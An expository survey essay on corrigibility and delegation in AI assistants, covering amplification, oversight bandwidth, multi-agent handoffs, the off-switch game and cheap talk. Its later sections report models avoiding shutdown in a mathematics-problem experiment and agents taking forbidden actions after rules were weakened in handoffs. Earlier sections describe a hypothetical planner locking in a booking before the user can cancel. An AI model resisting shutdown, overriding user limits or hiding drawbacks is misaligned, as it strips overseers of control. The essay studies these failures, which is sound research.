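Here µ(Q) is the probability that a person who picks questions at random would pick Q. One way to pick a question is to think of a large one and take a piece of it, so a piece that could belong to many large questions is more probable, and less complex, than any of them. If every question splits into 16 pieces, a piece is sure to be simpler than the original only if it leaves out about 5 bits of information, which means that someone who sees the piece could guess the original with a probability of at most 1 in 32. Christiano was certain that this wasn't the right definition and expected to find a better one.

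By this measure, "How warm is this place in that month?" is a good sub-question, because it could belong to thousands of tasks. "Would someone who loved Crete but can't sleep in humid heat enjoy Bali in February?" almost reveals the original question, so it is a bad one. But it contains what a helper needs to know about the traveller. Making a sub-question about taste safer to hand out may therefore make it harder to answer well.

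Dai gave translation as an example of an ability that is lost when a task is divided. A translator who has learned from many sentences can translate a new one but can't write down how. If each copy of the translator sees only a word or two, none of them can use that skill. Christiano agreed but replied, "I propose to go on breaking tasks down anyway." Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might have no knowledge of French and could only recommend a dictionary.

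Dai then applied the analogy to understanding people. Knowing what someone means and what would help them may also be a skill that works only on whole situations. Overseers who see only small pieces would take requests too literally, missing other meanings. A traveller who asks for "somewhere quiet" might get a place with few people, a place with little traffic or a hotel with thick walls.

Christiano proposed that the system could consult outside sources, including human experts, and store what it learns. A system that had forgotten French could hire a translator, and one that couldn't interpret "quiet" could ask a person. Dai objected that if the knowledge comes from outside, the small copies contribute little beyond following literal instructions, and ordinary machine learning might as well learn from the sources directly. Dai's second objection was that an attack could mislead the outside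 experts. Showing them large pieces exposes them to attacks, but showing them small pieces loses the information they were supposed to provide.

Christiano called Dai's case reasonable but not decisive. Dai later wrote that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigible, thinking it included a nearly human ability to understand the user. Christiano needs only a starting point that stays corrigible and gets better at understanding users as the group grows. They still disagreed about whether this is possible. For a question of taste, the outside source could be the traveller, if the system recognises that it should ask.

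### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight

How much a copy can do depends on how much it may read. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two pictures of the overseer that Christiano's posts could suggest. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, a person has between 15 minutes and a day for each question and can read as much of the material as that time allows. In *low-bandwidth oversight*, the overseer may see only inputs from a limited set, but can pass on other information without looking at it.

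Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that a set of 10⁸ possible questions contained no attack, "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and unsure about anything in between. He based the lower figure partly on how many questions people could test. Ten people who each made up a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million in a year of full-time work. Searching deliberately for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as asking random questions, so a test equivalent to 100 million random questions seemed feasible.

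Saunders translated these numbers into amounts of text:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any combination of words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical English allows more words because much of it is predictable. Ten words are enough for "Does the traveller prefer a warm beach to a glacier?" but leave no room to say who the traveller is or why they want a break.

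With so few inputs, a lookup table of the overseer's responses to each of them could replace the overseer. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a large collection of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

A table of the traveller's own responses would contain a great many quick reactions, which is close to what Armstrong takes a person's preferences to be. The table would be less useful for preferences that require longer consideration. Someone might need to see a whole photograph of a beach to say whether it is unspoiled, and reactions to six pixels at a time are unlikely to replace that.

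Christiano has some evidence that large judgments can be broken into smaller ones. In an informal game, one debater tried to convince a judge that an image showed a cat by pointing to its ears, then to the lines that formed an ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could check. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and took this as a strong sign that a group could classify images in small pieces. But two people may agree on every pixel in a picture of a beach and still disagree about whether the beach is unspoiled.

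High-bandwidth oversight avoids most of these losses, and Saunders thought a version of it was possible with the technology of the time. Its weakness is security, because one misled copy could mislead others. Saunders warned against mixing the appeal of one version with arguments for the other. For example, someone may find IDA plausible because they imagine people spending an hour on each question, then grow more confident because Christiano believes it can work, even though Christiano's main hope rests on the low-bandwidth version.

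### Copies that have read different things

Copies of the asker start with the same preferences, but those preferences may diverge. Suppose one copy of the traveller spends fifteen minutes reading about Bali's beaches while another reads about Alaska's wildlife. If the traveller had no settled preference, each copy may now choose the place it read about.

The group could ask a copy that has read nothing. Reading won't have influenced that copy's preference, but the copy may have no idea what a week among glaciers is like. A third option is to have one copy read about both places, but then the reading order may matter, as the speaking order does in a debate.

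*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses a more sinister version. Someone watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. They can review their reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

The proposed defence is to compare that person with hypothetical versions of themselves who saw other advertisements. Beforehand, the person had no strong preference among the many advertisements they might have seen. If almost all the other versions think the paperclip plan is bad, the one enthusiast has probably been manipulated. The comparison doesn't require anyone to understand how the advertisement worked. Christiano and colleagues call this defence their best guess and expect many complications.

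If a traveller used this method to choose a vacation, it could show that only the copies who read one particular brochure want to go to Bali. If half the copies preferred Bali and half preferred Alaska after reading ordinary, honest material, the method wouldn't settle the choice, and the traveller may have no settled preference.

### Handing judgment to a trusted successor

Christiano and colleagues also suggest using changes in a person to answer questions that are too hard for that person today. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is mainly about getting an AI system to say honestly what it knows about simple facts, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. In an appendix, they discuss how honest answers to such questions could guide a powerful system towards what people value.

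Asking someone to rate the distant future won't work, because they may lack the concepts to judge it. They can judge the next 24 hours, however, and decide which possible version of themselves they would trust to take over. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The AI system considers many actions and predicts the people each could lead to, such as the user tomorrow if the system locks the door and the user tomorrow if it doesn't.
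2. The user asks factual questions about these people, for example whether one of them missed a meal, and picks the one they would most like to hand their judgment to.
3. The system predicts whom that successor would pick in turn, and repeats this many times.
4. It chooses the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

By default, people would probably pick a slightly later version of themselves to delegate to, but they could choose somebody wiser. The procedure replaces one very large question about preferences with a long chain of small ones, plus factual questions about what has happened to each successor. Similarly, a traveller might leave the choice of destination to the person they will be on Sunday, after a good night's sleep and an evening with a guidebook, rather than to the person they will be after an hour with a salesperson.

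Small errors can build up. If each successor had a 1 per cent chance of making an error that nobody later corrected, only about 37 per cent of chains would get through 100 handovers without one. Christiano and colleagues answer that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's choices today always affect who they become tomorrow. That is true, but it shows only that the procedure needn't increase the risk.

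They also think an AI system only has to keep people safe and preserve their ability to decide later, and doesn't need to predict in detail what people will think far in the future. This suits questions that can wait, but a traveller whose flight leaves on Monday has to decide using the judgment they have before then.

### What Ought tested

Ought tested whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them up, which Saunders listed among the considerations that could favour high-bandwidth oversight. In one experiment, programmers took turns of about ten minutes on mathematical puzzles, each continuing from what the previous person had left. In another, which Ought described in 2020, participants evaluated short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The group caught some false claims, but participants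 disagreed so often about whether a step was valid that the method was unreliable even for arguments of a few steps.

Neither experiment involved an asker's tastes. A film review expresses a critic's taste, but the critic's opinion of the film is a fact that anyone can find in the text. The participants were also strangers to one another. The experiments could therefore show how well people reason with little context, but not whether a group of copies would keep one person's values.

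### Teams of AI agents

Developers can copy software exactly, and now do so routinely. In many AI products, a *lead agent* splits up a request and sends the pieces to *sub-agents*, which often run the same model, as in the experiments in *Lost in Delegation*. The agents are then copies of one another but not of the user, and each sub-agent receives only what the lead agent writes to it. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), sub-agents generally don't have access to the whole task. Some developers also deliberately make the sub-agents different. In the system that *SemaClaw* (2026) describes, each sub-agent has its own persona and interprets its instructions accordingly, while the lead agent receives only the result.

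*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can build other AI agents, distinguishes three ways to lose a detail of what a user wants: the lead agent may never obtain it, may know it but not pass it on, or may pass it on to a sub-agent that still gets it wrong. In the test, the lead agent sometimes failed to pass on answers that people had given it. The researchers could measure such losses only for the names of data fields, because they could check whether a name appeared in the finished code. A preference such as a traveller's dislike of humidity would be much harder to trace.

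Explicit rules often get lost in delegation, even though they are easier to trace than tastes. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Li and Wang in which a single agent lost none of the company policy facts it needed. In the same study, with one mid-sized model, a lead agent working with sub-agents lost 85 per cent of them.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a rule can also lose its force while remaining in the text. In one of their invented office tasks, an agent has to send a summary to a supplier, but the security team hasn't approved it. A reviewing agent notices the problem. The next message describes the approval as a formality, and the agent that receives it sends the summary. The researchers compared several ways of passing on such a requirement, running each 48 times.

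| How the requirement was passed on | Lost its force | Agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25% | 0% |
| Normal handoff | 100% | 54% |
| Compressed handoff | 100% | 83% |
| Aggressive compression over several handoffs | 100% | 79% |

These figures don't show how often this happens in real products. The researchers wrote some of the handoff conditions to make the requirement harder to preserve, and they told the final agent to proceed despite a mere caveat. The repairs are more informative: in a separate test, restoring the full description of the problem reduced forbidden actions from 85 per cent to none. In another, adding only a label that told the agent to stop also reduced them to none, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73 per cent. For a traveller, "Don't book anywhere humid" may therefore work better after delegation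 than "The traveller finds humidity difficult".

Lead agents also add things that the user never said. *Lost in Delegation* reports that GPT-5, when asked for the release year of a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*, told its sub-agent to look up a song with the same title. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was the song's release year, not the novel's. Across four models and four kinds of fact, single agents were right 75 per cent of the time about events after their training, compared with 64 to 66 per cent for teams. On older facts, which the lead agent was more likely to know, teams did about as well as single agents. A lead agent seems most likely to distort a question when it knows little about the subject, and it usually knows little about a new user's tastes.

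The models in that experiment were about a year old, but newer ones make related mistakes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When agents delegated part of a task, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened limits their user had set, such as a maximum price or a requirement for approval. The researchers describe the failures but don't report how common each one was.

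### How often agents fail to ask one another

A sub-agent that lacks a preference could ask for it. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied could look up other available agents, but they often contacted none of them. Whether they did depended mostly on whether the task said that another agent had a missing document. One agent reported that an expert's report had not been provided, although an agent it hadn't contacted had the report. An agent is even less likely to ask for a missing preference, because task descriptions rarely mention that one is missing.

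Poor communication looks rare in other counts. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,600 runs of seven systems, which failed between 41 and 87 per cent of the time. Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026) reports that failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8 per cent of those failures and withholding information 0.85 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for disobeying the task's requirements. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs and found that poor information sharing was among the rarest labels.

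*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used Cemri and colleagues' definitions and found much more withholding, in 18.5 per cent of conversations between small models. Training the models to collaborate reduced some other failures but not withholding, which occurred in 18.7 per cent of conversations afterwards. These rates are higher than Cemri and colleagues' partly because they are shares of conversations rather than of all failures. Some of the tests also gave agents private facts, so there was more to withhold.

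Counting failed runs is also a poor way to measure whether an agent has followed the asker's tastes. If an agent books a valid flight to a place the traveller will dislike, a test that checks only the booking will record a success. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues studied rules, they found that in a quarter of the runs with a light summary, the requirement was no longer binding even though the agent did nothing forbidden.

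*AgentAsk* (2025) adds a module that checks for likely misunderstandings whenever one agent passes work to another, and asks a clarifying question if it finds one. This can recover a preference that another agent in the team already knows. But if nobody asked the traveller, as often happens with current assistants, the sub-agents can question one another indefinitely without learning the preference.

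A simpler remedy is to give every helper the user's own words. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which repeating the original request at each step reduced unauthorised actions, and another in which a separate channel for the user's constraints restored constraints that summaries had dropped. But both remedies show each helper more of the task, and low-bandwidth oversight protects helpers by limiting what they see. A system could instead pass along a pointer to the traveller's wishes, to be opened only when they matter, but a copy that sees ten words at a time might not recognise when they do.

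## Why finding a person's values and then optimising for them can go wrong

A group of copies that doesn't know what the user wants can treat this as another sub-question. Christiano gives an example of how this can go wrong. One copy asks, "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. Another copy, the planner, then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Together, these steps can produce a system that resists the user's attempts to correct it, even though each step seems harmless on its own.

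The planner has only an estimate of the user's values, but it is asked to treat that estimate as the goal. Suppose the traveller picked the hot trip over the wild one, so the description gives the sunbather's weights, which are 95 per cent likely to be right. By those weights, Bali is worth 0.63 and Alaska 0.53. If the traveller phones to cancel Bali, the planner won't take the call as evidence about the weights, because it already takes them as settled. It calculates that cancelling would only lose 0.10. To do best by the description, the planner might therefore buy a non-refundable ticket before the traveller can object.

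Christiano warns in *Corrigibility* (2017) that even a slight difference in values can turn such a system and its user into adversaries. The harm depends on what kind of mistake the description of the user's values contains and how many options the planner searches.

### Picking the option that looks best

Suppose a planner estimates the value of many options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is the option's true value plus an error. The true values and the errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

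The best-looking of 100 options has an average estimate of about 3.5 but an average true value of about 1.8. An option can look good because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and here the two contribute equally. The planner gets less than it estimated, but still does much better than picking at random, which would give 0 on average. Searching more options also helps, as the third column of the table shows.

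| Number of options | Estimate of the chosen option | Its true value | Its true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | less than 0.001 |

So mistaken estimates alone don't make a wider search harmful. In the last column, the errors come from a Cauchy distribution instead of a normal one. A Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but it has *heavy tails*, meaning that it produces enormous values far more often. With more options, the winner is increasingly likely to be the one with the most extreme error, and its true value has almost nothing to do with why it won. For example, a travel site with 10,000 hotels may list one whose price is missing two zeros, and a planner looking for value for money will choose it.

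A commenter on *Corrigibility* suggests judging each option by a pessimistic estimate, several standard deviations below the middle of its likely range. This helps if the planner knows which estimates are less reliable, such as those for hotels with two reviews instead of 2,000. It makes no difference in the table, where every estimate is equally uncertain, so all of them drop by the same amount.

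Even when the errors have heavy tails, the option the planner chooses is no worse on average than a random one, because the errors are independent of the true values. The planner does worse than choosing at random when whatever raises its estimate also lowers the true value.

### Attributes that nobody mentioned

Optimising for a person's values can go wrong when the description of those values leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but tells an AI system about only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If one were any higher, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise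 an attribute in the goal.

Their example is a recommender system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. No score can fall below 0, and the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the goal. Suppose the platform starts with low scores on those two and high scores on the others.

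| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total in the goal | Total the designer cares about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete goal works well at first, so a designer who checked only the first half of the process would approve of it. By the end, the platform is worse than when it started. The loss would be larger if diversity and well-being could fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if each further gain in an attribute adds less utility, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, pursuing any incomplete goal eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level.

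The sunbather left mosquitoes out of the table of attributes. This omission can do only limited harm when the choice is between Alaska and Bali. But a planner that searches thousands of rentals for warmth, wilderness and ease may choose a cabin beside a swamp, which is warm, wild and always available because the mosquitoes keep other people away.

One remedy is to make the system leave everything outside its goal as it was. That prevents the loss in the model, but in practice the system would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Another remedy is to let the person revise the goal at regular intervals. At the start, revenue and engagement quality are the right attributes to pursue, because raising them slightly takes very little from the other two. Midway, all four are equally worth raising, and the designer should change the goal or stop the system.

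Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that carefully revising the system's goal can keep improving the outcome for the person, provided that the system never lowers an attribute omitted from the goal without gaining something in return. If the system might do damage for almost no gain, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Either way, the person has to be able to change the goal or stop the system, and a system that treats its first description of the person's values as final has a reason to prevent both.

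### A better question for the planner

Christiano would have the planner instead ask "what should I do?", given that the description is only its "best guess about the user's values". Reporting a best guess is still useful, but it is a mistake to look for whatever behaviour scores highest by that guess.

In the vacation example, this changes how the planner responds to the phone call. Suppose hikers are ten times as likely as sunbathers to call and cancel Bali. The call lowers the probability that the traveller is a sunbather from 95 to about 66 per cent. Bali now has an expected value of about 0.57 and Alaska about 0.60, so the planner should accept the cancellation. Unlike a planner that treats the weights as certain, it would also have had some reason to ask another question before booking.

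Wei Dai had assumed the description would include uncertainty, because omitting it seemed too obvious a mistake. Dai asked why Christiano's version isn't just ordinary *value learning*, in which an AI system infers a person's values, tracks its uncertainty and seeks information when it is worth the effort.

Christiano replied that uncertainty isn't enough, because the planner must also represent that the values it is optimising for are supposed to be the user's. Otherwise it can't identify evidence about them. A planner that is unsure whether warmth deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.2 has to treat the traveller's complaints as evidence about that weight. The planner should also check its own reasoning. If it works backwards from the goal and starts planning to stop a "meddlesome human" from interfering, it should recognise that step as bad and drop it.

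Dai accepted that blocking such steps goes beyond ordinary value learning. But Christiano admitted he didn't know exactly what a person in the planner's place should do to remain corrigible. He thought being sensible wouldn't be enough, because the person would also need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. The replacement question therefore specifies what to avoid, but not a complete method for avoiding it.

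### Which preferences to serve

The planner also needs to know which of the user's preferences count. A *narrow* preference concerns the immediate purpose of a task, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. A *short-term* preference concerns what should happen soon, and can include gaining money or staying in control. A *long-term* preference concerns how the user wants the future to go. Any of these can be *as elicited*, meaning what the user says when asked, or *on reflection*, what they would say after thinking it through with better information.

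| Preference | As elicited | On reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | "Book the 9 a.m. flight" | Book the 7 a.m. flight, because the later one misses the ferry |
| Short-term | "Sort out my trip" | Arrange the trip, keep it refundable and report any problems |
| Long-term | "I want to see the world" | Whatever part travel would play in the life they would choose after years of thought |

Christiano wants AI systems to serve the short-term preferences a user would have on reflection. *Corrigibility* explains why he chooses short-term preferences over long-term ones. A system that pursued the user's long-term values might let the user switch it off only when it calculated that this would serve those values, and a small error in the calculation could make it refuse. A system that serves short-term preferences switches off because the user wants it to at that moment. Christiano argues that a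 system doesn't need a very accurate model of people to predict that they want it to switch off when they press the button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Such a system would also try to improve its model, because the user would want it to, so it could start out roughly correct and get better.

Reflection is added because people can't always tell whether they are in control. A traveller may be happy with a booking because they don't know that the helper hid its drawbacks. They wouldn't complain if asked now, but they would object if they understood what the helper had done.

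Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term" in two incompatible senses, a modest one when he argued that the system would be safe and a much broader one when he argued that it could compete with systems that have fewer ethical constraints. Christiano answered that the modest versions describe steps in training, each limited to what the overseer can do, and that the finished system would use much greater abilities to work out what the user would want.

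A commenter pointed out that a system may also ignore its off switch if it believes that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Earlier in the discussion, Christiano had said that a well-calibrated system that decides not to be corrigible should be right on average. That is a weak guarantee for someone pressing the button, because they most need the button to work when the system is wrong. A traveller who says "stop" probably wants the helper to stop first and discuss deeper preferences afterwards.

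### The off-switch game

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a helper whose only goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it doesn't know at first and has to learn from the person's behaviour. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a helper in a simple version would let someone switch it off. The helper can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

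Their co-author Stuart Russell later gave an example. An AI assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice could be anywhere from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely.

| What Rob does | Expected value to Alice |
|---|---|
| Books the hotel | 10 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Proposes the hotel and lets Alice decide | 18 |

If Alice knows what she wants, she will approve the hotel whenever its value is above zero. This has a probability of 0.6, and the average value in those cases is 30, so letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. In general, writing U for the value of the action, the gain from deferring over the next best choice is

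gain = min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

For Rob, this is the smaller of 18 and 0.4 × 20 = 8, so he saves 8 on average by letting Alice veto a hotel she would dislike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the reasoning is the same as for the value of information, since Rob learns from Alice's decision whether the booking is good for her.

The gain from deferring comes from Rob's uncertainty. If Rob believed that the value was between 5 and 15, booking would still be worth 10 on average, but Alice would never refuse, so deferring would gain nothing. Rob would then have no reason either to keep the off switch working or to disable it.

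Alice's mistakes can give Rob such a reason. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, whatever the stakes. With the original range, deferring is worth 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 8 = 12.8, which is still better than booking at once. Deferring becomes worse than booking at once if her error rate is above about 31 per cent. With the range from 5 to 15, any errors make deferring worse, because Rob already knows the booking is good and Alice can only spoil it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch, but an overconfident helper would treat an adult the same way.

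Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested this with helpers that learned a person's tastes from their choices, such as between two risottos, one with more butter. In each of 1,000 simulations, the helper learned from 30 choices, some of them mistaken, then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. A helper that, like Christiano's planner, kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred. Helpers that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they used rough approximations.

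Benavoli and colleagues also show that if consulting the person has any drawback, a helper with no uncertainty will never do it, even when the person makes no mistakes. Rob's gain from deferring is 8, so booking without asking would be better if the interruption made Alice worse off by more than 8.

Developers can't solve this by making a helper as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a helper with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. For example, someone who has to approve every hotel, flight and restaurant has delegated little of the work of planning a trip.

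### When the helper has nothing left to learn

If a helper defers because the person knows something it doesn't, it may stop deferring once it has learned what the person knows. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this objection to using uncertainty about values as a source of corrigibility. Instead of obeying a request to shut down, the helper could do better by staying on, learning all it can about its goal and then pursuing that goal itself.

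In the hotel example, suppose Rob could find out exactly how much Alice would enjoy the hotel by reading her old messages. He could then book it only when its value was positive, which is worth 18, the same as letting Alice decide if she makes no mistakes. If she makes mistakes 20 per cent of the time, deferring to her is worth only 12.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their model that the off switch is the only source of information, and they accept that a helper with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives three conditions for deference: the helper must have no other source of information, must be uncertain to the right degree, and must regard the person's decisions as reasonably sound.

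If Rob has learned Alice's tastes correctly, she gets the hotels she would like. This can go wrong if none of the hypotheses Rob considers is true. Suppose a hotel is worth −10 to Alice because of noise from a nightclub, but Rob considers only hypotheses about price and comfort. After reading all the messages, Rob might estimate the hotel's value at 25, explain Alice's refusal as a mistake and book it anyway.

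*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on this point between Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argued that the objection works only if the system becomes certain of a badly wrong goal. He said a sensible prior should prevent this by never giving the truth a probability of zero, and that a system that remained uncertain would act cautiously and ask permission. He added that if the system's final goal gave people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would still be far better off than through their own efforts.

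Yudkowsky answered that the system can stop deferring without being certain. It will stop looking for evidence once it expects that finding more won't be worth the effort, and it can foresee this and protect itself in advance. He also expects that any rule people can currently write down for learning values would settle on a goal far from what they want.

The article concludes that the main question is whether the system could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The work on omitted attributes gives some reason to worry, since a goal that left out two of four attributes looked good for the first half of the process. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives another, because even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't reveal their preferences without further assumptions. If those assumptions are wrong, more evidence may make the system more confident without making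 it more accurate. Russell's answer is stronger when the system can detect that none of its hypotheses fits well and treats this as a reason to keep asking.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a request to shut down should change what a system believes, because the request is evidence that continuing may be harmful. An emphatic request is stronger evidence. Thorstad compares the system to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when told to. A system that resisted a clear warning of catastrophe would have to be badly confused about what people want or largely unconcerned with it, and Thorstad argues that those who expect this need to say why. The argument is about catastrophes, where a warning carries a lot of weight. Treating requests as evidence gives less protection against smaller mistakes, because Rob could consider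 Alice's complaint about a hotel and still think that she was wrong.

### Training systems to accept correction

Some AI models have carried on with a task after learning that they would be shut down. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models at the time, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When instructed to allow it, o3 avoided it in 2 per cent of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still did so in 72 per cent. Researchers at DeepMind found that three leading models complied fully once the instructions explained how to shut down.

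The models could have produced these results without wanting to survive, because they had a task and nobody had told them that shutting down mattered more. In this they resemble a planner working from a description that leaves out the user's wish to be able to stop it. But a helper that serves a user's tastes will often face unstated wishes too.

One way to remove the incentive is to make a system indifferent to how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to compare outcomes only when they take the same length of time, and to choose at random between shorter and longer runs. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds and learned to do nearly as well as possible for each length. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins instead of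 100. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a method that should not reduce an agent's performance as long as nobody asks to change its goal. The method lets the agent reject such changes without penalty, scores each action by how well it would turn out if the agent did reject them, and adds a small bonus for accepting them.

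Suppose an agent's task is worth 10, disabling the off switch costs 1, and the person is about to press the switch.

| Action | Original score | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject the shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept the shutdown | 0 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch, reject any shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept any shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformation changes the agent's best policy from rejecting the shutdown to working normally and accepting it. The agent no longer gains anything by disabling the switch, because its score is already calculated as if the shutdown won't interfere with the task. Unlike the off-switch game, this approach doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what the person wants, or even to pursue the person's preferences.

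Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. In one, agents had to accept legitimate shutdown commands and disable illegitimate ones. Agents trained with the method usually did both, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the other, agents could receive a new goal while picking fruit. Hudson's method came closest to the intended behaviour, although simply giving a large reward for accepting the new goal also worked well. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for large language models.

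Even if the agent accepts correction, somebody has to send it, and harm may come first. Hudson's method makes an agent accept changes but doesn't make it tell people enough to know when to ask for one, so the designer would have to build that into the original goal. If a helper books the cabin beside the swamp and never mentions the mosquitoes, the traveller will have no reason to cancel before arriving.

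## Delegating to helpers with different preferences

A helper might also leave out the mosquitoes because it gains something when the traveller goes to Bali. Travel agents earn commission and doctors have other patients waiting, yet people rely on both. Economists have worked out when it makes sense to use a helper who knows more than the asker but wants something slightly different. Their answer depends partly on whether the helper or the asker has the information.

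### A travel agent on commission

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. The helper knows a fact that the asker doesn't, and the right action depends on that fact. In the most common version, the fact θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an action *y* leads to these losses:

asker's loss = (y − θ)²

helper's loss = (y − θ − b)²

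The *bias* b is how far the helper's ideal action lies above the asker's, and both of them know it.

Suppose the cheapest quiet room in Bali costs between $100 and $300 a night, with every price equally likely, and only a travel agent knows the price. A traveller who pays less gets a noisy room, and one who pays more wastes money. The agent earns commission and wants the traveller to spend $20 more than necessary. On a scale where $100 is 0 and $300 is 1, that $20 gives b = 0.1.

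The traveller can guess, decide after asking the agent, or let the agent book. The best guess is $200, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083. If the agent books, they always spend $20 too much, so the loss is b², or 0.010. The table also includes a greedier agent, who wants the traveller to spend $60 too much.

| How the traveller decides | Average loss, b = 0.1 | Average loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
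| By guessing | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| After one message from the agent | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| By letting the agent book | 0.010 | 0.090 |

The first agent should do the booking. With the second, the traveller should keep the decision, because the traveller's own guess is typically off by about $58, while the agent would be off by $60 every time.

### Why advice becomes coarse

Asking the agent for the exact price doesn't work. If the traveller believed the answer, an agent who knew of a $180 room would say $200. A traveller who expected this would subtract $20, so the agent would say $220 instead, and so on.

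A vaguer message can be believable. Suppose the agent says only whether the room costs more or less than $160. The traveller then pays the middle of the remaining range, which is $130 after "less" and $230 after "more". If the room costs exactly $160, the agent would like the traveller to pay $180, which is $50 from either payment, so the agent has no reason to prefer either message. The agent does better by saying "less" at any lower price and "more" at any higher price, so it tells the truth.

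A boundary at $200 would fail because an agent with a $190 room would say "more". The traveller would pay either $150 or $250, and the agent wants $210, which is closer to $250.

Economists call messages like these *cheap talk*, because the helper can send any of them without penalty and the asker can't check them. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, a helper with a different ideal will in effect report only which interval the fact lies in. With two intervals, the boundary in this version is at 1/2 − 2b. It reaches zero when b is 1/4. For larger b, a single message conveys nothing, because the agent would always say "more".

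In this model, letting the agent book is better than relying on one message whenever that message would convey any information. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that an asker prefers to hand over the decision as long as the conflict isn't too large relative to the asker's uncertainty. If the room could cost anything from $100 to $500, the traveller's guess would typically be off by about $115, so even the greedier agent would be worth using.

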